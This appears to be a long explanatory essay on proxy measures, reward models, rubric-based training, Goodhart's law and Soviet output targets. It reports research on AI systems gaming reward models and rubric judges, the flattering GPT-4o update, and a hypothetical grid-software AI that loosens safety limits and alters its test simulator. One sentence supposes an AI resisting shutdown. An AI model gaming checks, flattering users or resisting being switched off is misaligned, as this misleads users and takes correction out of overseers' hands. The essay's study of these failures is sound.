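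All the competitors in a given run care about the goal equally, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if people who cared competed with people who didn't. The indifferent people could reach the same score with less strain, which should help them win. But people who care have an extra reason to work hard, which might keep them in the contest. A version with both kinds of people could test which effect is stronger.

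## The view that capable AI can pursue goals nobody can define

Some people conclude that the claim about society's direction rests on an outdated premise, because machines no longer need a definition of a goal in order to pursue it. A woman can ask a friend to plan a nice evening for her parents without saying what would make it nice. The friend knows roughly what people of that age enjoy, asks a question or two, and books a table somewhere quiet. In 2014 no machine could handle a request like that, so Christiano's conference organisers were left with an endless list of criteria, imitation or a questionnaire. A language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, can now handle the request as worded.

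### Understanding vague aims

Ngo made this argument in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. People can learn a new task from a few examples and follow loose spoken directions because their intelligence is general. Ngo expected the same of AI, so the more general a system became, the easier it would be to train it toward a vague aim. He thought this undermined stories like the one about the police. A system that hides crime from surveys while people try to catch it out has to anticipate victims, journalists and judges, and much of what it needs to know about them isn't in crime figures. A system that can do that should also understand what the council meant by "reduce crime".

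A capable AI might understand what people want and not care, as a con artist understands his victim's wishes. Ngo answered that the danger would then be the familiar one of an AI with the wrong goals, and would have little to do with measurement. But the two problems are harder to separate than he suggests, because training on a score may be how the AI got the wrong goals.

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on Christiano's 2019 essay, offered another reason for cautious optimism. Human values may combine easily measured goals with complicated models of the world. A parent's hopes for a child, for example, might start from simple signals such as a smile or an empty plate, and become richer through what the parent knows about friendship, school and growing up. If so, a machine with simple goals and a rich enough model of the world could represent what we care about. Kulveit said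 he didn't know whether this was true, and that the match with human values might fail as systems grew more capable. Even if it is true, developers would still have to find the correct combination of goals and model among the many that score well.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to a different step. He thought Christiano's story assumed that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now. People with capable AI would naturally use it to reason better, so Shah somewhat expected the problem to be solved by default. The friend who wanted to help Bob think about his vote would have an excellent research assistant. This works only if developers train the assistant in a way that teaches it to help Bob think, rather than just to make him feel that he has.

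### How to score an essay without defining a good one

Suppose a developer wants an AI to write good essays and can't say what makes an essay good. The most common approach starts by showing people two essays on the same subject and asking which is better. The developer then trains a *reward model*, a program that learns from these choices to give any essay a score, r. The scores are supposed to predict the choices:

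P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ turns any number into a probability: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). If essays A and B have the same score, the formula gives a 50 percent chance that a reader will prefer A. The chance is 73 percent if A scores one point more than B, and 95 percent if A scores three points more.

The reward model's scores are poor guesses at first. When it has given A a 73 percent chance of being picked and the reader picks B, training lowers A's score a little and raises B's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score essays that nobody has read. It then scores essays produced by the writing AI, and training makes the AI more likely to produce essays like those with high scores. The writing AI may get much better even though nobody has defined a good essay.

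The formula's scores leave out some information. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of answers to the same open-ended questions and found pairs of answers on which opinion split almost evenly. The formula gives both answers in such a pair equal scores. It would do the same for two essays that every reader found equally dull, so the scores alone can't show which essays have passionate admirers.

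A second approach is to write down part of what makes an essay good. The list is called a *rubric*, and a language model acts as the judge, deciding whether an essay meets each item. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that in plain words is:

score = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / total of all weights

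| Item | Weight | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear claim | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the main objection | 4 | No | Yes |
| Cites evidence | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Contains a factual error (bad) | 3 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 8/12 = 0.67 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

Essay B wins despite its error, and the developer may or may not have wanted that. But anyone can see why it won and change the rubric's weights, which is much harder with a reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a problem with a checkable answer is a rubric with one item. So between a sum and an essay there is a range of tasks that people can partly check.

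A rubric, like a reward model, produces a single number. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a judge that marks a piece of writing on each rubric item and comments on its strengths and weaknesses. The program then divides the total marks by the maximum to get the reward. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) objects that such training discards most of the judge's feedback, because it treats two essays with the same score identically even if the comments on them were quite different. A reward model can also become outdated, according to *POLARIS* (2026), because training changes how the AI writes until its essays no longer resemble the ones people compared.

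Developers can write general principles that apply to all tasks instead of a rubric for each one. Mahmoud and colleagues trace the use of rubrics in training back to Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022. An AI judge compares two answers using a principle, such as choosing the more honest one, and its choices help train a reward model much as people's choices would. Companies combine these approaches. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the criteria the company uses to score answers in training, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave.

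### How well this works

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained AI models on two tasks without checkable answers. A small model wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and a larger one planned experiments in AI safety research. Since human experts are expensive, a much stronger AI stood in for them, critiquing and scoring each piece. When they trained the models directly on these scores, the stories gained 39 points out of 100 and the research plans gained 18.

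This took about 100,000 graded pieces, far more than a human expert could read. Ye and Benton therefore trained a judge to imitate the expert and gave it fresh critiques as the writer improved. This method achieved about 80 percent of the full gain for stories with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings, and the whole gain for research plans with 10 times fewer. Without the expert's help, the judge had achieved only 8 percent of the gain for stories and 39 percent for plans.

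When Ye and Benton trained another judge on the expert's scores without the critiques, the writer learned to exploit it much sooner. This is good evidence that language can convey an aim that a score can't. It is weaker evidence that the stories were good, because the same AI expert both set the target and measured the gain, and human readers might have disagreed with it. When training on the expert's scores went on for longer, the writer's output became repetitive, which a judge who scores one story at a time can't easily notice, and Ye and Benton had to cut training short.

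Other results are similar but more modest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which combining checked answers with rubrics worked better than using either alone. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 requests with about seven criteria each to train a small model to follow complicated instructions. On a separate test, the model did at least as well as before on eight of nine kinds of instruction. The largest improvement, of 4.5 percentage points, was in punctuation.

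A capable machine can also produce a disappointing result when its instructions are vague. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent create tests for other AI systems, so the agent had to decide what was worth testing and how to test it. In one setting, a person gave the agent its aim in a single sentence. The test was to show whether an AI can tell when researchers have really answered a reviewer's criticism of their paper. In another setting, a person wrote detailed instructions and selected the sources. A good test of this kind is hard but fair, so lower scores are better as long as the test is valid, which AI judges checked.

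| Guidance from a person | Score of Claude Opus 5 on the resulting test |
|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own subject) | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and sources | 65.9 |

Claude Opus 5 had played no part in making the tests. The model that made them scored 90 on the test it had made unaided, 84 on the one-sentence version and 44 on the version with detailed instructions. Each test had only ten tasks, and the selected sources may explain some of the difference. Still, a single sentence was enough for the agent to build a working test, and a person who knew the field could get a much better one by giving more detail. Li and colleagues expect this advantage to change as models improve.

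### Approval is a measure too

A reader's choice between two essays is quick and easy to count, like Bob's vote. Christiano's defenders can therefore reply that these methods still rely on a measure, but of the reader's approval instead of the essay itself, and a reader can approve of an essay that isn't good.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. To see where approval and quality diverge, they needed to know the true quality of every answer, and asking people would have cost too much. They replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion adjustable settings, and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion settings, to imitate these choices. They then selected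 answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them.

The smaller models' scores kept going up. The true score rose with them at first and then fell. When the method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, the true score followed this formula:

true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the writer would normally produce, and it grows slowly with n. The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. With made-up values of 2 for a and 0.5 for b, keeping the best of about 150 essays makes d equal to 2 and gives a true score of 2. Keeping the best of about 22,000 makes d equal to 3, and the true score drops to 1.5, even though the reward model gives this second essay a higher score.

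Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly helped. A larger writing model did not overshoot more than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that more capable models always exploit reward models more, but both writing models are tiny by today's standards.

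The pattern has held up since. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for the human judge, to measure how much additional comparisons help. The best true score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises that quantity by only about 40 percent. More approval data lets developers optimize further before quality suffers, but each further improvement takes far more data than the last.

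Rubrics have the same weakness. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model to answer medical questions, using a strong AI judge to score its answers against a rubric for each question. Three leading AI models then compared its answers with those it had given before training. They preferred the trained version on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but the original on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about one point higher on completeness, nearly three points lower on conciseness, and about one point lower each on accuracy, relevance and overall quality.

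The likely reason is that people can list what a good answer should include far more easily than all the ways it can go wrong. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90 percent of the weight rewarded answers for including something. A model can earn those points by writing more, and some of what it adds will be false. If the judges who did not use the rubric were right, this is proxy failure in the strict sense. But those judges were also AI systems and may have faults too.

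A better judge helps. During the medical training, the share of newly earned credits that all three leading models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent with a weak judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with a strong one. Developers should therefore get judges that are harder to fool as AI improves. But even with the strong judge, which applied its rubric fairly well, the trained model gave worse answers because the rubric was flawed.

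Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random error, where the bias includes favouring length and flattery. Problems start when training raises the bias instead of the quality. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. It also summarises *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the writer never faces the same one twice. *Rubric Dropout* checks for exploitation by having a stronger judge grade the same answers. Ye and Benton stop training when the expert's score starts to fall, collect new critiques, and then resume. They found that exploitation of an unaided judge began within a few hundred steps and was difficult to reverse.

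Most of these checks rely on a better judge than the one used in training. Such a judge probably exists for short stories and medical answers, but it is less clear who could judge whether an AI adviser had made a town wiser.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot flatter its users, agree with their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

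OpenAI had added a training score based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. A thumbs down usually means that something has gone wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the mistake to too much attention to short-term feedback.

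The tests before release looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the figures than to the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

This case supports both sides. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery in plain language, but a count of clicks still helped to override it. People also chose the count over a judgement they couldn't quantify, much as Christiano feared. On the other hand, OpenAI noticed within days, withdrew the update and promised to block future releases on the basis of such judgements, even when the figures look good. It could do so because flattery is fairly easy to recognise once somebody looks for it. If a chatbot made its users slightly less thoughtful over ten years,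 testers would find that much harder to detect.

### Does skill at short tasks carry over?

Nobody can train an AI on thousands of completed lives, so its skill at helping people live well would have to come from practice on shorter tasks. Ngo and Christiano debated in 2021 whether this could work. Ngo expected developers to train AI to follow many kinds of instructions on short tasks, and he expected the AI to then follow new instructions on long ones. Such an AI would have no particular bias toward measurable goals, because people can give instructions about anything.

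Christiano replied that an AI's skill might carry over to longer tasks without its judgement improving. A system that makes good predictions over one minute, ten minutes and a hundred may well make them over a thousand. Developers could also give it some practice on long tasks, and he thought it realistic to collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans. But an AI that had learned to earn high ratings over ten minutes might learn to earn them over ten years, which is different from learning to do what people would want if they fully understood the situation.

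An AI that learns to write essays from readers' choices may learn to write what the reader asked for, or what the reader will pick. On a 500-word essay, both lead to nearly the same behaviour. But if a school asks the AI for a ten-year plan, an AI that learned to do what was asked will produce a plan for educating the pupils, while one that learned to get picked will produce a plan that the governors will rate highly each time they review it.

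Ngo thought the first lesson was the more natural one. In training, an AI constantly works from people's instructions but doesn't need to see its own scores, so its aims are more likely to form around what people intend. Early on, it is also bad at fooling people and gains little by trying. Ngo accepted that the argument weakens wherever fooling people would earn a higher score. Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in how people graded them and could form simple pictures of the grading process.

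The rubric results give Christiano some support. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical training with a weak judge and writing models up to four times larger, the larger models exploited the judge about as much as the original model had. If generality by itself made it easier to learn what people mean, the larger models might have done better. But all three models were small, and the experiment shows what they wrote, not what they were trying to do.

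Ngo also had some confidence in checks made after training. Training scores have to take little effort to produce because developers need so many of them, but people can put far more effort into examining a finished system. Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying the most powerful AI for years. An AI that had never trained on those examinations would have had no practice at passing them. Christiano pointed out that developers would keep the systems that passed and discard the rest, which makes the examination a target too. Ngo thought this selection would be weak because an examination that takes a year allows very few attempts.

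Ngo seems right about the pressure, but a later check is useful only if it measures something different from the training score. OpenAI ran a separate trial with users after training, but it measured much the same thing as the thumbs-up button, which was whether users were pleased. The expert testers, who were looking at something else, did sense a problem.

Even the best test of an AI has to end at some point. Christiano imagined developers who train an AI on people's ratings after a week and check it against their ratings after a year, although what matters is how people would rate the results after a century. An AI that pursues ratings and one that pursues what people really want could both do well throughout that year, so the developers couldn't tell which training method produces which AI. He didn't think this made the second kind of AI unlikely, and would argue to pessimists that people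 who really tried had at least a 25 or 50 percent chance of getting it. To optimists, he would argue that the chance was at most 50 or 75 percent.

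## When does pursuing a partial measure destroy what it leaves out?

People will often give an AI a measure that leaves something out. This may do no harm. A city that judges its transport department only on punctual buses may keep all its trees, because running buses on time doesn't use up trees. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a harder case, in which everything people care about draws on the same limited resources. In that model, fully pursuing a partial measure drives everything it omits down to the lowest possible level. Whether this leaves people worse off depends on further conditions.

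### A robot with part of the list

The model describes a person who can change the world only through a robot. The person cares about n features of the world, such as health, beauty and income. Each feature is a number with a lowest possible value, and more of it is better. Three functions describe the problem:

- true utility = u(all n features)
- proxy utility = û(fewer than n of the features)
- cost(all n features) ≤ 0

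True utility is how good the world is for the person. The person can't write it down in full, so they give the robot the proxy. The cost function represents limited resources. Every feature uses some of these resources, so once they run out, more of one feature means less of another. The robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as the resources allow.

If this process reaches a stable end point, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If beauty, which the proxy omits, were still above its minimum, the robot could remove a little of it and use the freed resources to raise income. That would raise the proxy, which includes income but not beauty, so the robot would not have finished. The same reasoning applies to every omitted feature, however much people value it and whatever method the robot uses. Similarly, the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model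 dropped discussion because test preparation used the same hours.

The theorem doesn't show that the result is bad. Suppose a charity divides £5 million between a programme it can measure and one it can't, and each pound does twice as much good in the measured programme. A manager who maximises the measure will put all £5 million there and leave nothing for the other programme, which is what the charity should do.

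Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, a website that recommends content, turns out worse. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100 because users have limited attention. If none of the four can fall below zero, the site does best with 5 of each, for a total of 20.

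Say the site starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers set it to maximise revenue plus engagement, which are easier to measure. As attention shifts, the total can rise to 20. But the site keeps shifting attention until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which brings the total down to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true utility also rises, levels off and then falls, whichever two features the designers choose. Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models produced a curve of the same shape.

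### How bad it can get

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved when the harm has no limit. The condition is *compactness*, which holds if, for every level of utility, the set of feasible worlds at least that good is closed and bounded, ignoring for now the lowest possible values of the features. Loosely, whatever level is chosen, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach a world that is either infeasible or worse than that level.

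If compactness holds and some omitted feature can fall far enough, maximizing any partial proxy can push true utility below any given level. Without compactness, this isn't guaranteed. Diminishing returns are a common reason for compactness to hold, because each additional widget adds less to people's lives than the one before or takes more resources to make.

### Happiness and beauty

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth tests these results on a world with only two goods, which could be happiness, x, and beauty, y. Neither can go below 0. True utility is x + y, and the limit on resources is:

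2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a good therefore doubles its share of the cost. The best plan is to spend 10 on each good. Since 2^3.32 is about 10, this gives about 3.32 units of each, worth about 6.64 in total.

Now suppose that people can measure happiness but not beauty, so they maximise x alone and end with no beauty. Zero beauty still uses 1 unit of resources, because 2^0 = 1, and the other 19 produce 4.25 units of happiness. The final world is worth 4.25, wherever they started. The table shows two societies taking one possible route to it, with happiness first in each pair.

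| Stage | First society | Worth | Second society | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| All spare resources spent on happiness | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Beauty cut to 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| Beauty cut to 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

The society that starts at (3, 3) loses 1.75, and the one that starts at (2, 2) gains 0.25. Both would have done much better if they had stopped once they had used up their spare resources. At the end they give up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness.

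### Neth's two objections to compactness

Compactness holds in this example, yet the society that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. Neth concludes that compactness is too weak a condition to explain proxy failure. The result based on compactness shows only that people would lose if some omitted feature could fall far enough, and here beauty can't fall below 0. If places could become hideous and not just plain, with beauty as low as −10, maximising happiness would end near (4.32, −10), a world worth −5.68, and both societies would lose heavily.

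Neth also thinks that compactness is too strong, because it rules out any view that limits how bad things can get. Suppose true utility is σ(x + y), where σ is the function developers use to turn reward-model scores into probabilities. Every world then has a utility between 0 and 1. If the chosen level is 0, every feasible world is good enough, however far beauty falls, so compactness fails. But people still rank the worlds the same way. Going from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) still makes things worse, lowering utility from about 0.998 to 0.986. Neth adds that there are separate reasons to doubt that utility is unlimited, since unlimited utilities cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

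### Two kinds of balance

Neth replaces compactness with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible world where true utility is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its lowest value. In his example, a university department measures its success by counting publications. Maximising the count drives the significance of its papers to the minimum, so it can't produce the best possible department if that department would publish papers of some significance. Both societies in the table meet this condition because their best world contains 3.32 units of beauty, yet they end with none.

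People whose lives have improved may not mind missing the best possible world. Neth's stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, compares the outcome with the present. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its lowest value, and every feasible world with that feature at its lowest is worse than today's. The department meets this condition if its papers now have some significance and no number of trivial papers would make up for losing it. Counting publications will then eventually leave it worse off than it is now. A world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, so the society at (3, 3) also meets the condition, but the society at (2, 2), whose world is worth only 4, doesn't.

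Neth also measures how much people lose. The *ideal proxy loss* is the value of the best world minus the value of the world the proxy leads to, about 2.4 for both societies. This is the most value they should give up to find out what they really value and pursue that instead. The *actual proxy loss* is the value of the starting world minus the value of the final one. It is 1.75 for one society and −0.25, a small gain, for the other.

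These conditions assume less about value than compactness does. Actual Balance requires only that people can say which of two worlds is better, and Minimal Balance requires only that one of the worlds achievable with available resources is best. Someone can use either condition to argue for protecting wisdom or friendship without claiming that they have a true score.

Actual Balance is convincing partly because it assumes much of the conclusion, for example that a world without friendship would be worse than today's. The theorem adds only that fully pursuing the proxy leads to such a world. Whether the argument applies to a particular society is still a matter of judgement. Most people would probably say that a rich country resembles the society at (3, 3) when it comes to friendship. A country short of food and medicine may be closer to (2, 2), and could gain from pursuing output even if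 this seriously harmed other things.

### Which Goodhart effect this is

Omitting something that matters is only one reason measures fail. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimisation can break the statistical link between a goal and its proxy.

| Effect | What breaks the link | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses errors in the measure | The top scorer in an exam is probably able, but probably also had a lucky day |
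| Extremal | Optimisation pushes the world into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds | Wind gauges may read too low in winds stronger than their makers designed them for |
| Causal | Acting on the world changes whatever connected the measure to the goal | A company builds windmills where the wind is strong, and the windmills slow the wind |
| Adversarial | Other people with different goals exploit the measure | British officials in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill |

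Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers the extremal effect. In Neth's example, happiness matters in its own right, people measure it without error, and nobody cheats. More happiness makes the world better at first, and the harm begins only when people have to give up beauty to get more. The same harm can occur when officials reward other people for raising a partial measure. Manheim and Garrabrant would class that case as adversarial, even though the extremal effect causes the damage.

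The theorem includes no random error, so it doesn't cover the regressional effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result for that effect depends on how often the measure is wildly wrong. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pursuing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

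*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) added a benign form of the law. Suppose an exam score is ability plus luck, both follow bell curves, and ability has four times the variance of luck. The average ability of people who score above a very high cut-off is then about 80 percent of the cut-off. Among these people, scores are only weakly related to ability, but a university that raises its cut-off will still get abler students.

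The example of the strong form has occasional enormous errors, which tend to be largest where the goal's value is lowest. A bank that promotes the trader with the highest reported profits has a similar problem if the biggest figures come from traders who are hiding losses. In one version, choosing only cases that score above 100 lowers the average value of the goal from 1 to about 0.0001. So a noisy measure that omits nothing can still do great harm, but only when its errors have this kind of pattern. With ordinary errors, a noisy measure of everything people value is much safer than a precise measure of half of it.

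### Many people with different aims

The theorem describes one robot with one unchanging proxy and as much time as it needs. A society has many people and firms pursuing different things, and their aims may partly cancel out. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, give the example of a doctor who asks several AI systems which drug to prescribe. Each system aims to help the patient recover but also favours the drugs of the company behind it. Every drug has one maker, so if all the makers take part and their systems are equally biased, averaging the systems' aims gives every drug the same extra credit, and the average ranks the drugs just as the doctor would.

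Collina and colleagues prove that when a person's aims are close to some weighted average of the AI systems' aims, competition among the systems can serve that person almost as well as a perfectly aligned system would. In one version, the person tries all the systems and then commits to the best one. To test whether such averages exist, they had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios in place of a person, then reworded its instructions to create up to 100 slightly different judges. A weighted mixture of these judges matched the original much better than any single one did.

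The proof is about people getting advice, but its condition is also useful for thinking about a society dividing its resources. If some people work for happiness and an equally powerful group works for beauty, they may settle somewhere near (3.32, 3.32). But if every firm's measure leaves out beauty, so does every average of those measures, and adding more firms won't help. The theorem is therefore relevant to a whole society to the extent that people who pursue unmeasured goods lose their resources to people who don't. Christiano predicts that this will happen, but it is an assumption of the model, in which the robot controls everything.

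### Stopping early and growing richer

The theorem also doesn't specify how long the process takes. In the table, the society that starts at (2, 2) gains 2 before it loses anything, and a real society might take a century to make that gain.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a similar point about AI, using the example of a system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The system is scored on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. An incompetent system could hardly get its code accepted, but a very capable one might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, loosen the safety limits that trigger them, and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce the number of outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

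Marklund and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe unless its designers give it an enormous amount of information about what they want. Describing one safe outcome in full might take terabytes, and the designers might need to describe millions or billions of them, because most would be impossible to reach. The proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, which is doubtful. A second version lets the system generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between groups. People seem to generalise better than that, since someone who knows that a flood is bad can make a good guess about an earthquake.

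They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law". Even when designers can convey very little about what they want, there is a proxy that improves on the status quo if the system pursues it only moderately. If this carries over to societies, the slack that Ngo sees in firms and governments not only delays the harm but may also be part of why partial measures such as profit and GDP have done as much good as they have. Better tools for pursuing those measures would then remove an unplanned safeguard.

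Resources also stay fixed in Neth's example, whereas real economies grow. If the limit rose from 20 to 200, people who maximised happiness alone would end at about (7.64, 0). This is better than (3, 3), but far below the total of 13.3 they could have had with both goods. So growth can make up for the loss of beauty if happiness can substitute for it. But if people need both, as they would if true utility were x × y, growth can't make up for the loss, because utility without beauty would be zero at any level of wealth.

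### Changing the proxy along the way

Societies also revise their measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model so that the person looks at the world at regular intervals and can switch the robot off or give it a new proxy. This isn't enough if the robot might waste resources, because it could destroy a vast amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before the first review. The only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately.

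The result improves if the robot is efficient, meaning that it puts everything it takes from omitted features into the ones it is pursuing. The person should then choose as the proxy whichever features currently add the most value for a little extra resource. At (4, 2), for instance, a small amount of resources produces four times as much beauty as happiness, since 2^4 is four times 2^2, so the person tells the robot to pursue beauty. When beauty reaches 3, happiness has fallen only to 3.58, and the world is worth 6.58 instead of 6. If the next review comes too late, when beauty has reached 4, happiness is down to 2 and the world is worth 6 again. Improvement is therefore guaranteed only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

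Another remedy is to make the robot leave the omitted features unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best world the available resources allow. At each review, the proxy covers the features where extra resources do the most good and the least good, and the robot holds every other feature constant.

Neth replies that this assumes the original problem is already solved. People use a proxy because they can't measure some of what they value. To switch from happiness to beauty at the right moment, they would have to measure beauty and know how much it matters. If they could do that, they might not need a proxy. Holding something constant is also hard if they can't measure it.

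His own suggestion, "chill optimization", is that people pursue the best proxy they have until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires less knowledge, because they need to know only whether life is improving, not by how much. On the route in the table, the society that starts at (3, 3) would stop at about 6.58.

AI training has a version of this. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method in which a person writes a proxy and a program learns to pursue it. People then compare the program's behaviour with that of a reference system, and the method uses their choices to correct the proxy only where it gave high scores by mistake. Marklund and colleagues also consider continual updating promising, because designers can react to what a system does and the system can query outcomes it is uncertain about.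 They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

Neth thinks chill optimization is plausible for public policy, where officials can drop a target that is making things worse, though laws or institutions may give them reasons to keep it. But he accepts that it is often hard to tell whether things are getting better or worse. A policy's harm may appear years later, or a natural disaster may make a good policy look bad. Value capture would make it harder still, because people who had come to care only about happiness would see no decline. Using several proxies helps, but they can all miss the same good. An AI system might also resist being switched off.

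## What happened when institutions were run by targets?

From the late 1920s until 1991, the Soviet government ran almost its entire economy by output targets. This is the closest any real society has come to the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which controls everything and pursues only part of what people value. English hospitals, American schools and foreign aid agencies have also worked to targets, and researchers can compare institutions under strong pressure to meet a target with others under less.

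### Soviet output plans

Soviet planners told each factory how much to produce, and its managers earned bonuses for fulfilling the plan. In *The Problem of Success Indicators in Soviet Industry* (1958), the economic historian Alec Nove explained how the choice of units for measuring output distorted what factories made.

Suppose a mill has to produce 1,000 tonnes of steel sheet. Sheet 2 millimetres thick would cover twice the area of sheet 4 millimetres thick, and customers may want the area. But the plan sets a target only for weight, and thick sheet takes less rolling, so the mill makes thick sheet.

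Soviet factories that made many products had targets for gross output in roubles, which included the cost of the materials they bought. A clothing factory with a target of 100,000 roubles could meet it by making 2,000 coats from cheap cloth and selling them at 50 roubles each, or by making 1,000 coats from expensive cloth and selling them at 100 roubles each, with half the sewing.

Planners also tended to base next year's plan on this year's output, so a manager who far exceeded his target could expect a harder one the next year. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, repeat Nove's remark that a wise director would fulfil 105 percent of the plan but never 125. The officials who supervised factories had an interest in the same figures, so they often tolerated manipulation and sometimes encouraged it. Quality was hard to specify in a plan, and factories neglected it from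 Stalin's time to Gorbachev's.

The plans did increase output. The Soviet Union turned a backward economy into an industrial one, won a world war and rebuilt afterwards, and in 1961 its leaders publicly challenged the United States to a race in production per head. Official statistics exaggerated growth, but even Western estimates put it at 5 to 6 percent a year in the 1950s. By the early 1980s it had fallen to about 2 percent.

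In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen argues that output targets suited the early Soviet economy because the countryside had far more workers than it needed. A private firm stops hiring when another worker would cost more than he brings in, but a Soviet factory had a plan to fulfil and could expect the state to cover its losses, so it kept hiring. People who had added little on the farm now produced something. By the 1970s few spare workers were left, so further growth had to come from using people and machines better, which the plans did little to reward. This fits Neth's example, in which pursuing happiness alone does no harm until the spare resources run out.

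Other economists judge the Soviet record more harshly. In *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995), William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for each country's investment and its workers' education. Growth figures also leave out human suffering. In 1932 and 1933, millions of people starved after the state took grain from the villages to meet its procurement quotas.

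In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, tried to fix the measures. His reform gave factories fewer compulsory targets and replaced gross output with sales and profit, so goods that nobody bought would no longer count. Factories could also keep part of their profits for bonuses. But officials still set prices, largely by adding a margin to costs, so a high profit didn't mean that customers valued the product. They also still decided who supplied whom, so a customer who disliked thick steel couldn't go to another mill. Over the following years the ministries brought back many of the old targets and added new ones. The economist Gertrude Schroeder called the process a "treadmill of reforms".

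It is hard to say how much of the decline the targets caused. The Soviet Union also had state ownership, fixed prices and a police state, and the countries that copied its planning mostly copied these too. But the 1965 reform suggests that a better measure achieves little if customers still can't refuse the product.

### English hospitals after 2000

Bevan and Hood describe the system of targets Tony Blair's government introduced for English health care as a watered-down version of the Soviet one. The National Health Service (NHS) is free to patients, who often wait a long time for treatment that isn't urgent. In the early 1990s some waited more than two years. In 2000 the government announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for admission after a specialist put them on the list. It then lowered the limit in stages, to six months by the end of 2005.

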